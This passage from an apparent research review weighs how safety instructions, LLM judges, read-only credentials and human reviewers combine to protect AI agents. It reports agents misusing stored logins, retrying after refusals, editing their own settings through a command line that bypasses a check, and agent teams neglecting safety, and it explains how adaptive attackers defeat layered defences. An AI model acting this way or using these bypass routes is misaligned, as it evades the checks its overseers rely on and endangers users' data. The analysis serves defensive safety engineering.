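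Qwen3-30B's misuse of logins depended heavily on which safeguards were left. Across the final prompts from these loops, it misused logins in 2 of 200 runs when AUTH and at least one other safeguard remained, in 9 of 40 with AUTH alone, and in 89 of 200 without AUTH. The model solves only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks and often runs out of steps, but an incompetent agent trying logins at random would not produce this pattern.

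The effect was much smaller with capable models. With the same VERIFY-only harness, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna misused logins in 5% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 0%. The danger is therefore greatest when a developer tunes a prompt on a strong model and later sends some of the work to a cheaper one.

Removal tests on an unrelated safety prompt also gave opposite results for different models. When *SafeRedirect* (2026) deleted the instruction to leave placeholder text unchanged, failures rose from 3.0% to 23.3% with the model Kimi but went from 4.0% to 3.0% with another model. Deleting a different part of the prompt raised the second model's failures to 81.7% and made no measurable difference to Kimi's. A developer who tested only one of these models would have discarded the part that the other needed.

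### Two remedies and their costs

So and colleagues tried freezing the safety text while letting the improvement loop rewrite everything else. In four AppWorld loops where a language model proposed the changes, the final prompts kept all the original safeguards. Agents using these prompts solved 72.5% of ordinary tasks on average, more than with the final prompts of any other free-rewriting group, and misused no logins with DeepSeek and 1.9% with Qwen3-30B. In OpsSim with a tight step limit, freezing only CONFIRM kept all six loops protected. Agents using the resulting prompts solved about 95% of ordinary tasks, compared with 100% under the simplest gate. However, the researchers had to know beforehand that CONFIRM was the safeguard to freeze.

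Their other remedy accepts a change only if the remaining safeguards are still enough when each one is removed in turn. This needs no such knowledge, but it takes more testing and can reduce the number of ordinary tasks solved. In AppWorld it used 30 harm runs per safeguard and did not reduce that number. In the tight version of OpsSim it again kept all six loops protected, but the agent solved about 65% of ordinary tasks with the final prompts, 35 percentage points fewer than under the simplest gate. That was still far more than the 27% solved with the original full set.

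Neither remedy protects a safeguard's meaning. One loop with frozen safeguard text added a tip against "extra profile/account checks" elsewhere in the prompt, which undercuts PROFILE without changing its wording. When loops could rewrite the safeguards, they seldom deleted one outright and more often added conditions. One proposed version of PROFILE told the agent to check the account only if it was unsure who owned the login. With that version as the only safeguard, DeepSeek misused logins in 63% of runs, compared with 38% for the original wording, because the check ran only when the agent was already suspicious. The gate that removed safeguards one at a time let VERIFY be weakened in all three of its free-rewriting loops.

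Masking can also hide a harmful addition. The researchers ran GEPA, an existing prompt optimizer, three times, and it kept every credential rule word for word. But two of those times, it rewrote the notes to tell the agent to log in with the stored credentials. DeepSeek followed the rules and caused no harm. Qwen3-30B misused logins in 2 and 5 of 40 runs, which is suggestive but too few to give a reliable rate.

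### What counts as switching a safeguard off

Evaluators of layered defenses also usually remove one safeguard at a time, and the result can depend on how they remove it. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) surveyed 19 layered defenses against prompt injection. Evaluations of sixteen removed or isolated a part to measure its contribution, but only one fully explained what then happened to the inputs that part would have handled.

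Researchers tested their own gateway on 25,000 prompts. It sends borderline inputs to a small classifier and by default blocks anything left unresolved. Switching off the classifier changed between 12 and 674 decisions, depending on what "off" meant. When they instead left the classifier in place and held its answer fixed, it could change at most 152 decisions. All 152 were attacks that a "harmless" verdict would have released, so the classifier could help the gateway only by not letting them through. Much of the protection credited to the classifier came from the default rule.

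The result of testing an agent without its LLM judge depends on what the harness does with the actions the judge would have reviewed. Running them all and blocking them all would give opposite impressions of the judge's value. A test that deletes an instruction may miss its effect if the same rule appears elsewhere. PocketOS's agent, for example, had both Cursor's rules and the company's own, so deleting only one set might have changed nothing.

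### An instruction behind an external check

*Masked Erosion* supports the general point about masking better than any particular claim about an instruction and an external check. All of its safeguards were text that one model read, although AUTH is a label, not a command. It covers one kind of harm in each of two environments, and most of the loops proposed deletions on purpose, so its results don't estimate how often real prompts lose their safeguards. Seven of the 14 registered predictions behind its main claims failed, though none of the failures reversed a claim.

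Strong models also avoided several other harms without being told to. In a simulation involving private records, DeepSeek leaked nothing in 72 runs. In AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection, attacks succeeded in only 6 of 240 runs that had no written safeguard. These models may not need such rules, but their behavior then hides the missing rules, and a replacement model may behave differently.

So and colleagues came closest to testing the case of an external check with τ²-bench, a customer-service test. They deleted the sentences requiring the agent to verify customers' identities and to get confirmation before making changes. DeepSeek's rate of violations changed by at most 5 percentage points. The tools themselves enforce authentication, so an external check hid the effect of deleting the identity sentence. The agent still asked for confirmation before all 136 changes, so no tool appears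 to have hidden the effect of deleting the confirmation sentence. The missing identity sentence would matter if a new tool didn't enforce authentication, even with the same model. A new model could also stop asking for confirmation while the tools still enforced authentication.

This distinction limits how far the Qwen3-30B result generalizes. A read-only login works the same way whichever model uses it, so swapping the model alone doesn't remove that protection. A new tool, a broader permission, or a route around the check could weaken it. If the check is an LLM judge, replacing the judge's model could too.

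In *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, Hossain and Mahmud (2026) studied agents that can edit their own settings, including limits on where they may write and who may contact them. With no protection, GPT-5.6 Luna saved a forbidden change in 25 of 72 requests. An external check in the editing tool then stopped every forbidden change in 167 cases across two models. But the check covers only that tool, and the agent may give itself a command line, which can rewrite the settings file directly. During the tests, the command line became available only after a restart. In a later version, it becomes available within the same session, so the perfect result no longer applies to an agent that can bypass the check this way.

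They also tested written prohibitions, though never together with the check. A prompt naming the forbidden settings cut violations from 17 of 36 to 0 when users named the setting they wanted changed. When users described only a goal, such as reaching the agent from a laptop on the same network, violations went from 8 of 36 to 10. With a prompt describing the forbidden effects, there were no violations on requests that described goals, but 19 of 36 on requests that named settings. An instruction can therefore look useful or useless depending on how the test's users phrase their requests.

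With the check in place, either prompt would have looked unnecessary, because no forbidden changes would have been saved with or without it. The models still attempted a forbidden change in 65 of the 167 cases. When a check blocks every such change, a developer can still measure an instruction's effect by counting attempts. Counting attempts also shows whether a safeguard was tested at all. In another of Hossain and Mahmud's tests, no attack got through a safeguard, but the model had never attempted a harmful action, so the safeguard had nothing to block.

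If removing a safety instruction doesn't increase harm while an external check is in place, a developer may infer that the system doesn't currently need the instruction for the kinds of task tested. If the model doesn't attempt more harmful actions either, the developer may infer that the current model rarely needs the instruction for those tasks. Neither result shows what would happen without the check. To find out, the developer has to disable the check in a copy of the system where nothing real can be lost, and compare the harm with and without the instruction.

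Margin alone can be too crude for this comparison. Suppose that with the check disabled, the agent causes harm in 20% of dangerous tasks without the instruction and 8% with it. Both rates exceed a limit of 5%, so the margin is 1 either way, yet the instruction would prevent more than half the harm after the check failed. So and colleagues found a similar weakness in their own measure, since margin predicted the ranking of their prompts under Qwen3-30B less well than the expected harm after one random safeguard fails.

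An instruction can also fail as a backup. VERIFY would have given a developer using Qwen3-30B no second line of defense. Premise 4 can stay true until something changes, but it needs to be tested again with each new model, tool or permission. Leveson and Turner recommend recording the reasons for design decisions so that nobody undoes them by accident. A line in the configuration such as "instruction removed because this login is read-only" would warn anyone who later gives the agent write access.

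## How one safeguard changes the work of another

Deleting the instruction can change which proposals the model sends to the check, even if the model, tools and permissions stay the same. The check's miss rate depends on those proposals, so it can change too. Premise 5 of the argument for removing the instruction is that removal does not make the check's work harder, which would be easy to grant if the miss rate were fixed.

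Suppose an LLM judge misses 1% of blatant harmful commands and 20% of subtle ones. The agent proposes 10 blatant and 8 subtle harmful commands a month with the safety instruction, and 90 blatant and 10 subtle ones without it. Removing the instruction raises accidents from 1.7 to 2.9 a month, but a developer who looked only at the judge's miss rate would think the judge had improved, because that rate falls from 9.4% to 2.9%.

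### Repeated attempts

An agent that meets a refusal may also try again. Take a check that misses 2% of harmful proposals and an agent that makes 20 attempts at the same harmful goal:

1. The check stops any one attempt with probability 0.98.
2. If the attempts are independent, it stops all 20 with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67.
3. At least one attempt therefore gets through with probability 1 − 0.67, or about 33%.

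A harm like deleting a database takes only one successful attempt. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds depends heavily on whether the attempts are independent. In every row below, the first attempt has a 2% chance of getting through.

| How the 20 attempts are related | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
| The check gives the same verdict every time | 2% |
| In a tenth of tasks each attempt has a 20% chance, and in the rest none can succeed | 10% |
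| The attempts are independent | 33% |
| The agent learns from the first refusal, and each later attempt has a 5% chance | 63% |

The first row applies to a rule layer if the agent keeps sending the same command. Correlated attempts are less dangerous than independent ones because, when attempts are correlated, an agent that fails once will probably keep failing. If the agent changes its command after each refusal, any of the other rows could apply. An LLM judge may give different verdicts even on similar commands.

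If the agent followed an instruction to stop and report after the first refusal, the risk would stay at 2% in every row. Even an instruction that only cut the attempts from 20 to 2 would lower the figure for independent attempts from 33% to 4%.

### What agents do after a refusal

Coding agents seldom give up when a limit blocks them. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model and harness on 89 programming tasks, with and without restrictions on network access, files and administrator rights. On the 82 tasks that remained solvable, the share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7% under the strictest restrictions, while the share that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%. Runs that hit the network restriction averaged 10.5 network refusals, while runs that hit the limit on administrator rights averaged only 1.4 refusals for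 lacking those rights.

If each of those 10.5 refusals had been an independent attempt to get past a check with a 2% miss rate, the chance of at least one success would be about 19%. But the tasks were harmless and the agents had not been told about the restrictions, so these counts measure persistence rather than willingness to do harm.

Some agents repeat themselves. *MENTOR* (2026) describes an LLM judge that blocked 50 calls in a row from the model Gemma 4, each time because the agent had to ask the user for confirmation. The attempts were clearly not independent for that judge.

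Explaining why a call was blocked can reduce repeated attempts. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule layer around five Qwen models doing customer-service tasks. In one version, a refusal stated only that the call had not run, while in the other it also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer for confirmation. Over 1,390 conversations per version, the explanation cut blocked calls from 983 to 719. Attempts per blocked action fell from about 1.6 to 1.4, and the share of blocked actions that the agent later carried out properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. The models were fairly small, and the explanation came after a refusal, so the result is only indirect evidence about an instruction given at the start.

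The harness can also limit attempts without relying on the model. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that Claude Code counts refusals in each session and returns to asking the user after a set number of them. The guardrail that Naik and colleagues tested permanently blocks a call once the agent has used up its retries, then alerts a person and sends them the full history. If a check misses 2% of the time and attempts are independent, a cap of three attempts would limit the risk of a miss to about 6%.

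Approvals need a similar limit. In a case from *NOMOS* (2026), a customer confirmed a flight booking, the booking failed because of a formatting error, and the agent tried again without telling the customer. The external check blocked the second attempt because the first had used up the confirmation, and the agent transferred the customer to a person. If one confirmation covered every retry, the agent could make a booking quite different from the one the customer approved.

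A cap doesn't prevent first attempts, so if removing the instruction raises the number of tasks with a harmful first attempt from 10 to 50, the check has to handle five times as many of these tasks. Premise 5 is therefore most plausible for a hard limit such as a read-only login, which blocks the thousandth deletion as reliably as the first. It is much less plausible for an LLM judge. For a human reviewer, more proposals can either improve or worsen reliability.

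### The load on human reviewers

Reviewers who get too many alerts stop reading them, and the testers in Anthropic's study caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. The blog tianpan.co (2026) cites a 2013 study in which Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of warnings about insecure connections. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) argues that when an agent's guard routinely interrupts users, they learn to approve the most serious alerts without scrutiny, but it cites earlier research for this and doesn't measure it.

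A developer could reduce the load by making the check flag fewer actions, but it would then miss more of the actions it should flag. When Chen and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 as a guard, it flagged only 3.7% of the actions that were fine to run, but it allowed more than 57% of the actions it should have flagged. A safety instruction can reduce alerts without this trade-off because it prevents the agent from proposing some of the actions that trigger them.

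The number of alerts that safety instructions can prevent depends on what the external check blocks. *TACT-Bench* (2026) classified the calls that two guards blocked in harmless conversations, with 1,242 conversations for each guard.

| | Tool-Guard | Policy-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with at least one block | 32 | 307 |
| Blocked calls that the task did not authorize | 32 | 52 |
| Authorized calls that passed later, after a step such as confirmation | 0 | 175 |
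| Authorized calls that the guard never approved | 0 | 147 |

If a person reviewed every block, an instruction that prevented all the unauthorized calls would eliminate every review triggered by Tool-Guard but only 14% of those triggered by Policy-Guard. An instruction to complete the required steps first could prevent another 175 Policy-Guard blocks, bringing the total reduction to 61%. The remaining 147 blocks are the guard's mistakes, so changing how cautious the agent is would not eliminate them.

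The opposite worry is that reviewers lose concentration when real danger is rare. If an instruction prevented all 52 unauthorized calls, every remaining alert from Policy-Guard would be a false alarm, and a reviewer would soon learn to approve them all. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, mentions the need to fight complacency among people who guard nuclear sites against events that almost never happen. The remark is in a footnote and has no data behind it, so the evidence that rare alerts cause harm is weaker than the evidence that frequent ones do.

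The harm from reviewers losing concentration is also limited. Suppose an agent proposes 20 dangerous commands a month and a reviewer stops 16 of them, so 4 get through. If an instruction cuts the proposals to 4, a reviewer who then approves everything still lets through only 4. If reviewers were no better than Anthropic's testers, an instruction that prevented 14% of dangerous commands would be enough to offset a complete loss of attention.

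Nuclear sites use mock attackers to find weaknesses in their defenses. Similarly, an agent's developer could plant harmless imitations of dangerous commands among the alerts. This would keep reviewers attentive and let the developer measure how many imitations they miss.

### Sagan's argument against adding guards

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many American experts called for more guards at nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the facilities less secure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces long extracts from the paper, which describe three ways adding a safeguard can backfire.

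Each new component can introduce a common-cause failure, which Sagan calls a **common-mode error**. A spare aircraft engine keeps the plane flying if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. Sagan assumes for illustration that 40% of engine failures destroy the other engines. If each engine fails on 1% of flights (far more often than a real engine would) and the plane can fly on one engine, the chance of losing the plane is 1.0% with one engine, 0.8% with two and 1.2% with three.

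There are few ways a written instruction could disable an external check like this, but adding a new external check is riskier. *NOMOS* compiles written policies into blocking rules, and one draft rule would have blocked the tools for identifying a customer until the agent had identified the customer. The compiler caught the mistake, which would have kept the agent from taking any action in any retail conversation.

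**Social shirking** occurs when people do less because they expect others to make up for it. Sagan points out that engineers' theory of redundancy was developed for parts that are unaware of each other, but guards know about their colleagues. Norman, in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), suspects that shirking contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed the craft, and none noticed that some switches were upside down.

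**Overcompensation** means taking greater risks because a safeguard seems to allow it. Farnam Street's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986 after cold weather stiffened both a rubber seal and its backup in a booster rocket. The night before, four senior managers at Thiokol, the booster's manufacturer, had supported postponing the launch. They changed their minds after a NASA official told them that the backup would hold if the first seal leaked. Other accounts put more weight on pressure to launch, or on NASA's rules for deciding which risks were acceptable.

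Developers of agents can also rely too much on one safeguard and neglect others. Anthropic ran its cybersecurity exercises without the usual monitoring because it believed the network was sealed. Similarly, a developer who trusts a safety instruction might never set up a read-only login for the database. Deleting the instruction might then improve safety, if it made the developer notice that nothing else protected the database.

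The main objection to Sagan is that his argument doesn't establish how large these effects are. In his model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. In Bunn's version, each added guard instead reduces the others to 85% or 95% of their previous effectiveness. If one successful guard is enough to stop an attack, and the guards' successes are otherwise independent, the models give these chances of stopping it.

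| Guards | Sagan: minus 15 points each | Bunn: times 0.85 each | Bunn: times 0.95 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In Sagan's model, adding a sixth guard makes the whole force useless, while in Bunn's versions six guards are much better than one. Bunn notes that nobody has published data that would show which curve is right, and suggests collecting some from mock attacks. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, also argues that the pitfalls of redundancy had been overstated.

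Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulated all three mechanisms and found that only common-mode errors reduced security when acting alone. Shirking alone wasted guards without reducing security. But the simulation never let a guard's effectiveness fall below 55% of normal, which rules out the kind of collapse in Sagan's model. Its result therefore depends on an assumption, as does the result from Sagan's model that it was meant to test.

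### Diffusion of responsibility among agents

Unlike a rule layer, a language model can respond to information about the agents it works with, and so might do less than its share of the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine running on the same model. The study used five Anthropic models, with about 30 runs of each arrangement per model.

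In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals. The single agent wrote the whole program. In the team, a manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message each other.

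The share of cases the teams caught fell by 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only by about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap (3 points), and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model with a small gap on one task can therefore have a larger one on another.

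The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. A language model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, whether any had noticed that it was missing patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents. Averaged across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team, but only 4 points higher after the researchers adjusted for the three behaviors. On the news task, the same adjustment explained only 16% of the gap, and that could have been chance. The researchers observed these behaviors but didn't control them, so the adjustment can't prove that the behaviors caused the gap.

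Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when the researchers told them to look for safety problems in the whole system. Nor did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety. Two other changes worked better:

| Change to the team | Gain on sepsis task | Gain on news task |
|---|---|---|
| One coder leads on safety and may edit any file | 26 points | 1.5 points |
| The manager writes a safety specification for everyone | 15 points | 5 points |
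| Both | 32 points | 8.5 points |
| A single agent instead of a team | 24 points | 12 points |

The safety lead seems to have worked on the sepsis task by getting an agent to test and repair the program. The specification hardly changed how often agents tested, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made each coder's own decisions more cautious. Using both together was the most reliable remedy on both programming tasks, and it also worked best when teams running Opus 4.1 wrote consulting proposals.

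This suggests that "everyone is responsible for safety" is a weak instruction for a group of agents, and that a developer would do better to name one agent and give it the authority to act. The experiment is less informative about a single agent behind an external check, because dividing the work also narrowed each coder's assignment. A coder who ignored a fault outside that assignment may just have been following instructions.

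### Telling the agent about the check

A line in the prompt such as "a safety system reviews every command" could make a model less careful, much as the reminder about the second seal reassured Thiokol's managers. It could also make the model more careful, since it would expect the system to catch a bad command. None of these experiments tests either effect directly. Srinivasan and colleagues' review conditions come closest, because coders needed a reviewer's approval before they could finish. But the review changed the procedure as well as what the coders knew, so the results can't isolate the effect of knowing about the review.

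A developer could easily test this directly by running the same tasks in a sealed copy of the system, including the notice in half of the runs, and counting the harmful proposals in each half. If the notice raised them from 10 to 15 per 1,000 tasks, a judge that misses 10% of them would let through 1.5 per 1,000 tasks instead of 1. If the agent had a read-only login, the extra deletion attempts would make no difference.

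Some designs have to mention the check in the prompt. *AC4A* (2026), a permission system for agents, uses the prompt to set how the agent should respond when it lacks access, for instance by asking the user to grant it. Otherwise, a developer can leave the check out of the prompt and explain each refusal as it happens, which was enough to reduce repeated calls in Sankar and colleagues' experiment. The judge in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) works this way. When it blocks a command, it sends the agent the reason and an instruction to choose a safer alternative instead of trying the same operation in another form.

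## When two safeguards may be counted as two

An instruction that reduces a judge's work can make an agent safer without justifying a specific estimate of how much safer. A company that promises a customer it will lose data less than once a century has to decide how much each safeguard contributes to that figure. Chemical engineers make the same decision about alarms and valves, and they have strict rules about what they may count.

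### Layers of protection analysis

*Layers of protection analysis*, or LOPA, estimates how often one cause will lead to one kind of accident. AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, traces the standard book on the method, published in 2001, to a workshop held in 1997. The analyst begins with an *initiating event*, such as an operator pumping petrol into a tank that is nearly full, and estimates how many times a year it happens. Each layer of protection then reduces that frequency:

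accidents per year = initiating events per year × p1 × p2 × …

Each p is the probability that a layer fails when needed. A layer that fails one time in ten cuts the estimate by a factor of ten. If the final estimate is above the company's target, the company has to add or improve a layer.

In December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot north of London, and the vapor exploded. Britain's Process Safety Leadership Group later set out rules for such analyses in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*. A layer counts only if it meets three conditions:

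- It is *effective*. It detects the danger, determines what to do and acts in time, without help from another layer. A high-level alarm is not a layer until something or someone can also shut off the flow.
- It is *independent* of the initiating event and of every other layer. If two layers share a sensor, a valve or an operator, the simplest form of the method counts them as one.
- It is *auditable*, so that people can keep testing whether it works.

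Layers that look sound on paper often fail one of these conditions. *Are Your Credits Worthy?* (Lay, Long and colleagues, 2012), a paper by staff of the US workplace safety regulator, describes a refinery where reaching the valve that would isolate a leak meant climbing three 15-foot ladders and walking across a hot pipe. At another site, operators tested the emergency valves on a chlorine line every day by pushing the button, but nobody checked that the valves closed. Corrosion had jammed them, and when a hose failed, the chlorine escaped. Similarly, a developer who sends the LLM judge a test message each morning and gets a reply has learned only that the judge responds. To check that a forbidden command would be blocked, the developer has to send one through the whole harness.

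The rules are especially strict about people. If an operator's mistake starts the accident, the most cautious approach is to assume that the same operator will also respond wrongly to the alarm. According to Lay and colleagues, normal operating procedures and training also get no credit as safeguards, because they are part of ordinary plant operation. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, writes that before Buncefield, tank filling relied on operators both to control the process and to reduce its risk. Afterwards, sites added a final electromechanical layer.

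### Counting the layers around a database

Assume that the coding agent in the running example, with its safety instruction in place, tries to delete production data through its database login ten times a year. Assume also that it tries once every two years through the hosting provider, using an access token it has found. The consultancy Primatech points out that a safeguard may count as a layer in one scenario and not in another, so the two routes need separate analyses.

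| | Through the database login | Through a found token |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful attempts per year | 10 | 0.5 |
| Safety instruction | no credit | no credit |
| Rule layer that blocks deletion commands | ÷ 10 | no credit |
| Read-only login | ÷ 100 | no credit |
| Backups under a separate account | ÷ 10 | ÷ 10 |
| Permanent losses per year | 0.001 | 0.05 |

The total is about one permanent loss every 20 years. Nearly all of it comes from the rarer route, where the backups are the only protection, so making the read-only login ten times as reliable would hardly change the total. To reach one loss per century, the company needs a safeguard that also works against deletions made with the token. The provider could, for example, hold every deletion for 48 hours. If that stopped nine attempts in ten, the total would fall to about 0.006 losses a year, or roughly one every 170 years. The delay counts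 as a safeguard only if the provider also alerts someone who can cancel the deletion.

The first column also assumes that the rules and the login fail independently. If a shared cause disabled the rules in a tenth of the cases where the login failed, losses by that route would nearly double.

### Why the instruction earns no factor

The ten yearly attempts are the ones the instruction failed to prevent. If the agent would make 50 attempts a year without the instruction, the first row already includes the instruction's benefit, and dividing by 5 again would count it twice. The fuel-storage rules treat a shared component the same way. If a measure depends on whatever starts the accident, the rules include it in the estimate of how often the accident starts.

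A company that has never measured the rate would find it hard to defend starting from 50 and claiming a factor of 5 for the instruction as a layer, even though the arithmetic comes out the same. When the model has mistaken the production database for the test copy, the instruction "never delete production data" works only if that same model notices its mistake. Similarly, under the British rules, an alarm driven by a tank gauge gets no credit if a fault in that gauge causes the overfilling.

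An instruction to print the server's address before any deletion is a little better, because it gives the model new information. The rules call this a cross-check. They allow credit for people catching their own errors if a specialist has analyzed the type of error, the warning and the time available, but caution that checking often reduces risk less than people expect. With an agent, the developer can measure the effect by experiment. If the check prevents the wrong deletion in half of the cases where the model has confused the two databases, it can be credited with reducing the risk from that error by a factor of 2.

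A strict reading of the independence rule would also deny credit to an LLM judge that runs on the agent's own model. That seems too harsh for a judge that stops most of the agent's harmful commands. The British rules accept "sufficient" rather than absolute independence, given a detailed analysis of how each part can fail. But Chambers warns that this kind of analysis suits complex systems poorly, because their failures often depend on each other.

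LOPA requires independent layers because the analyst takes each layer's failure rate from tests of that layer alone. Agent developers can avoid this requirement by measuring the judge on the commands that their agent proposes, and the rules on the commands that the judge lets through. Multiplying the rates is then valid however strongly the failures depend on each other. If a judge misses 10% of hand-written harmful commands but 30% of the agent's own, the developer would credit it with reducing harmful commands by a factor of about 3 instead of 10. But the last layer's failure rate is the hardest to measure because few cases reach it.

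An instruction may still prevent accidents even when it earns no credit as a safeguard. Lay and colleagues give normal procedures no credit, but they advise companies to be slow to call any safeguard unnecessary, because risk estimates are so uncertain. In a European exercise, seven well-qualified teams assessed the same hypothetical ammonia store, and their figures typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

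Real analyses have similar weaknesses. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven studies that fuel-storage sites had submitted to the regulator. Some handled the dependence between initiating events and layers inconsistently. Some also split an initiating event into parts and treated the parts as independent, which can make the event look unrealistically rare. If the estimate of one loss in 20 years were too low by a factor of 100, the company would lose data about five times a year, and a safeguard it had not counted would be useful.

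### What AI developers claim for their layers

Public claims of defense in depth seldom include this kind of analysis. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, by Leonard Dung and Florian Mai, reports that OpenAI lists defense in depth as a core principle of its safety work and that Google DeepMind appeals to it in its plans against misuse. The principle can guide engineers, but it gives a customer no reason to multiply the safeguards' failure rates together.

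Anthropic says that two layers of its auto mode, an injection probe and a judge, "compound." The judge never receives the text that the probe scans, which is a good reason to expect the two to fail separately. But the error rates that Anthropic gave at launch describe the judge alone, so they don't show whether this happens. The chance that an attack gets past both layers is the probe's miss rate multiplied by the judge's miss rate on attacks that the probe missed.

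Trajectory Labs' test of the whole product can't fill this gap either. The latest Claude models resisted nearly every attack even when the checks were bypassed, so almost no attacks were left for the other layers to stop.

Researchers also make looser claims. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes an agent's safeguards as complementary and says that each layer "addresses a different failure mode". This is an argument about coverage, because if every layer handled a different failure, each failure would have only one layer against it, as in the found-token column. The survey also says that each layer fills gaps left by the others, and this second claim is the one that needs evidence of independence. In 2023, Ee and colleagues separated the two ideas, calling for layers that cover many risks (breadth) and cover them in several ways (depth).

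Yang measured how many harmful actions each added safeguard stops. That work is an exception to the complaint in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth."

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai ask to what extent the methods for making a model itself safe would fail together. To show why this matters, they consider ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The probability that all ten fail is one in 10 billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

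They then took seven techniques and seven conditions that might defeat them:

- Developers are unwilling to pay what the technique costs in money or performance.
- AI abilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to share human goals.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly.
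- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- What a model learns in safety training carries over dangerously to new situations.

For each of the 49 pairs, they used the literature to argue whether the condition would defeat the technique. For instance, training on human ratings requires people to recognize a good answer, so it fails where judging an answer is as hard as producing one. The counts below come from their table of results.

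| Technique | How it works | Defeated by | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training favors the ones they prefer | 5 of 7 | 0 |
| AI feedback | A model rates the answers by written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
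| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker models, which then learn from the result | 2 | 0 |

The three techniques at the top need few extra resources and fit current training methods, but they fail under almost all the same conditions. Every condition that defeats human feedback also defeats AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization. A developer who uses all three should therefore be reluctant to count them as more than one layer. Debate and representation engineering share only one failure condition, dangerous generalization, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them.

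These are the authors' judgments, and they call the analysis exploratory. The text also differs from the table in three places. It describes iterated amplification as prone to deception and collusion, while the table marks it safe from both. It also says that extreme capabilities would defeat Scientist AI, which the table leaves unclear. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four weaknesses instead of two and is no longer among the techniques with the fewest.

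Dung and Mai count a condition against a technique if it creates a non-negligible chance of failure, so two techniques that share a condition might still fail on different occasions. Their table also doesn't weigh how likely each condition is. The comparison leaves out monitoring and other external checks, so it is relevant to how many layers a developer may count inside the model, but it doesn't settle whether an instruction and an external check count as two safeguards.

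### An attacker who looks for the gap

Every correlation in this field is open to the objection that joint miss rates are averages over a set of cases, while an intelligent attacker chooses the case. In Yang's test, 7 of 560 harmful actions got past both the rule layer and the judge running on Claude Opus. If harmful actions turn up at random, 1.3% of them succeed, but an attacker who discovers one of the seven can use it every time. On this view, several leaky layers protect less than one strong layer, however weakly their misses are correlated.

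Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments support the objection. On Llama-2, attackers who adapted to the defenses got past the six combined safeguards about five times as often as expected from testing each safeguard separately.

The natural reply is that accidents and attacks need separate estimates. An agent that confuses two databases isn't searching for a weak point, so an average over realistic mistakes is the right figure for it. Ee and colleagues likewise proposed a separate analysis of what hostile actors do, alongside their other methods. The two estimates then add up:

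harm per year = accidents × joint miss rate + attacks × success rate of an adapting attacker

If an agent makes ten harmful mistakes a year and its safeguards jointly miss 1.3% of them, it will cause 0.13 accidents a year. One determined attacker every five years adds another 0.11 if he succeeds 57% of the time, the rate at which attackers beat the stack of six on the weaker chat model Vicuna. A new layer that halved the joint miss rate for mistakes would cut the total only from 0.24 to 0.18, but a developer who published only the figure for mistakes would report that the risk had halved.

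The reply holds for ordinary mistakes, which are common enough to estimate separately. In Zhang and colleagues' matched tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under everyday pressures than when someone had planted malicious text. The reply is weaker for an agent that keeps trying after each refusal. Even without hostile intent, such an agent is searching for a gap in the safeguards, so the joint miss rate for a single command understates the risk.

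How much credit a safeguard deserves also depends on whether the model is making a mistake or pursuing a goal of its own. A safety instruction may prevent many mistakes, but it deserves no credit in the second case. A read-only login deserves about the same credit in both cases, as long as the agent can't find another credential.

### Correlated failures in a safety case

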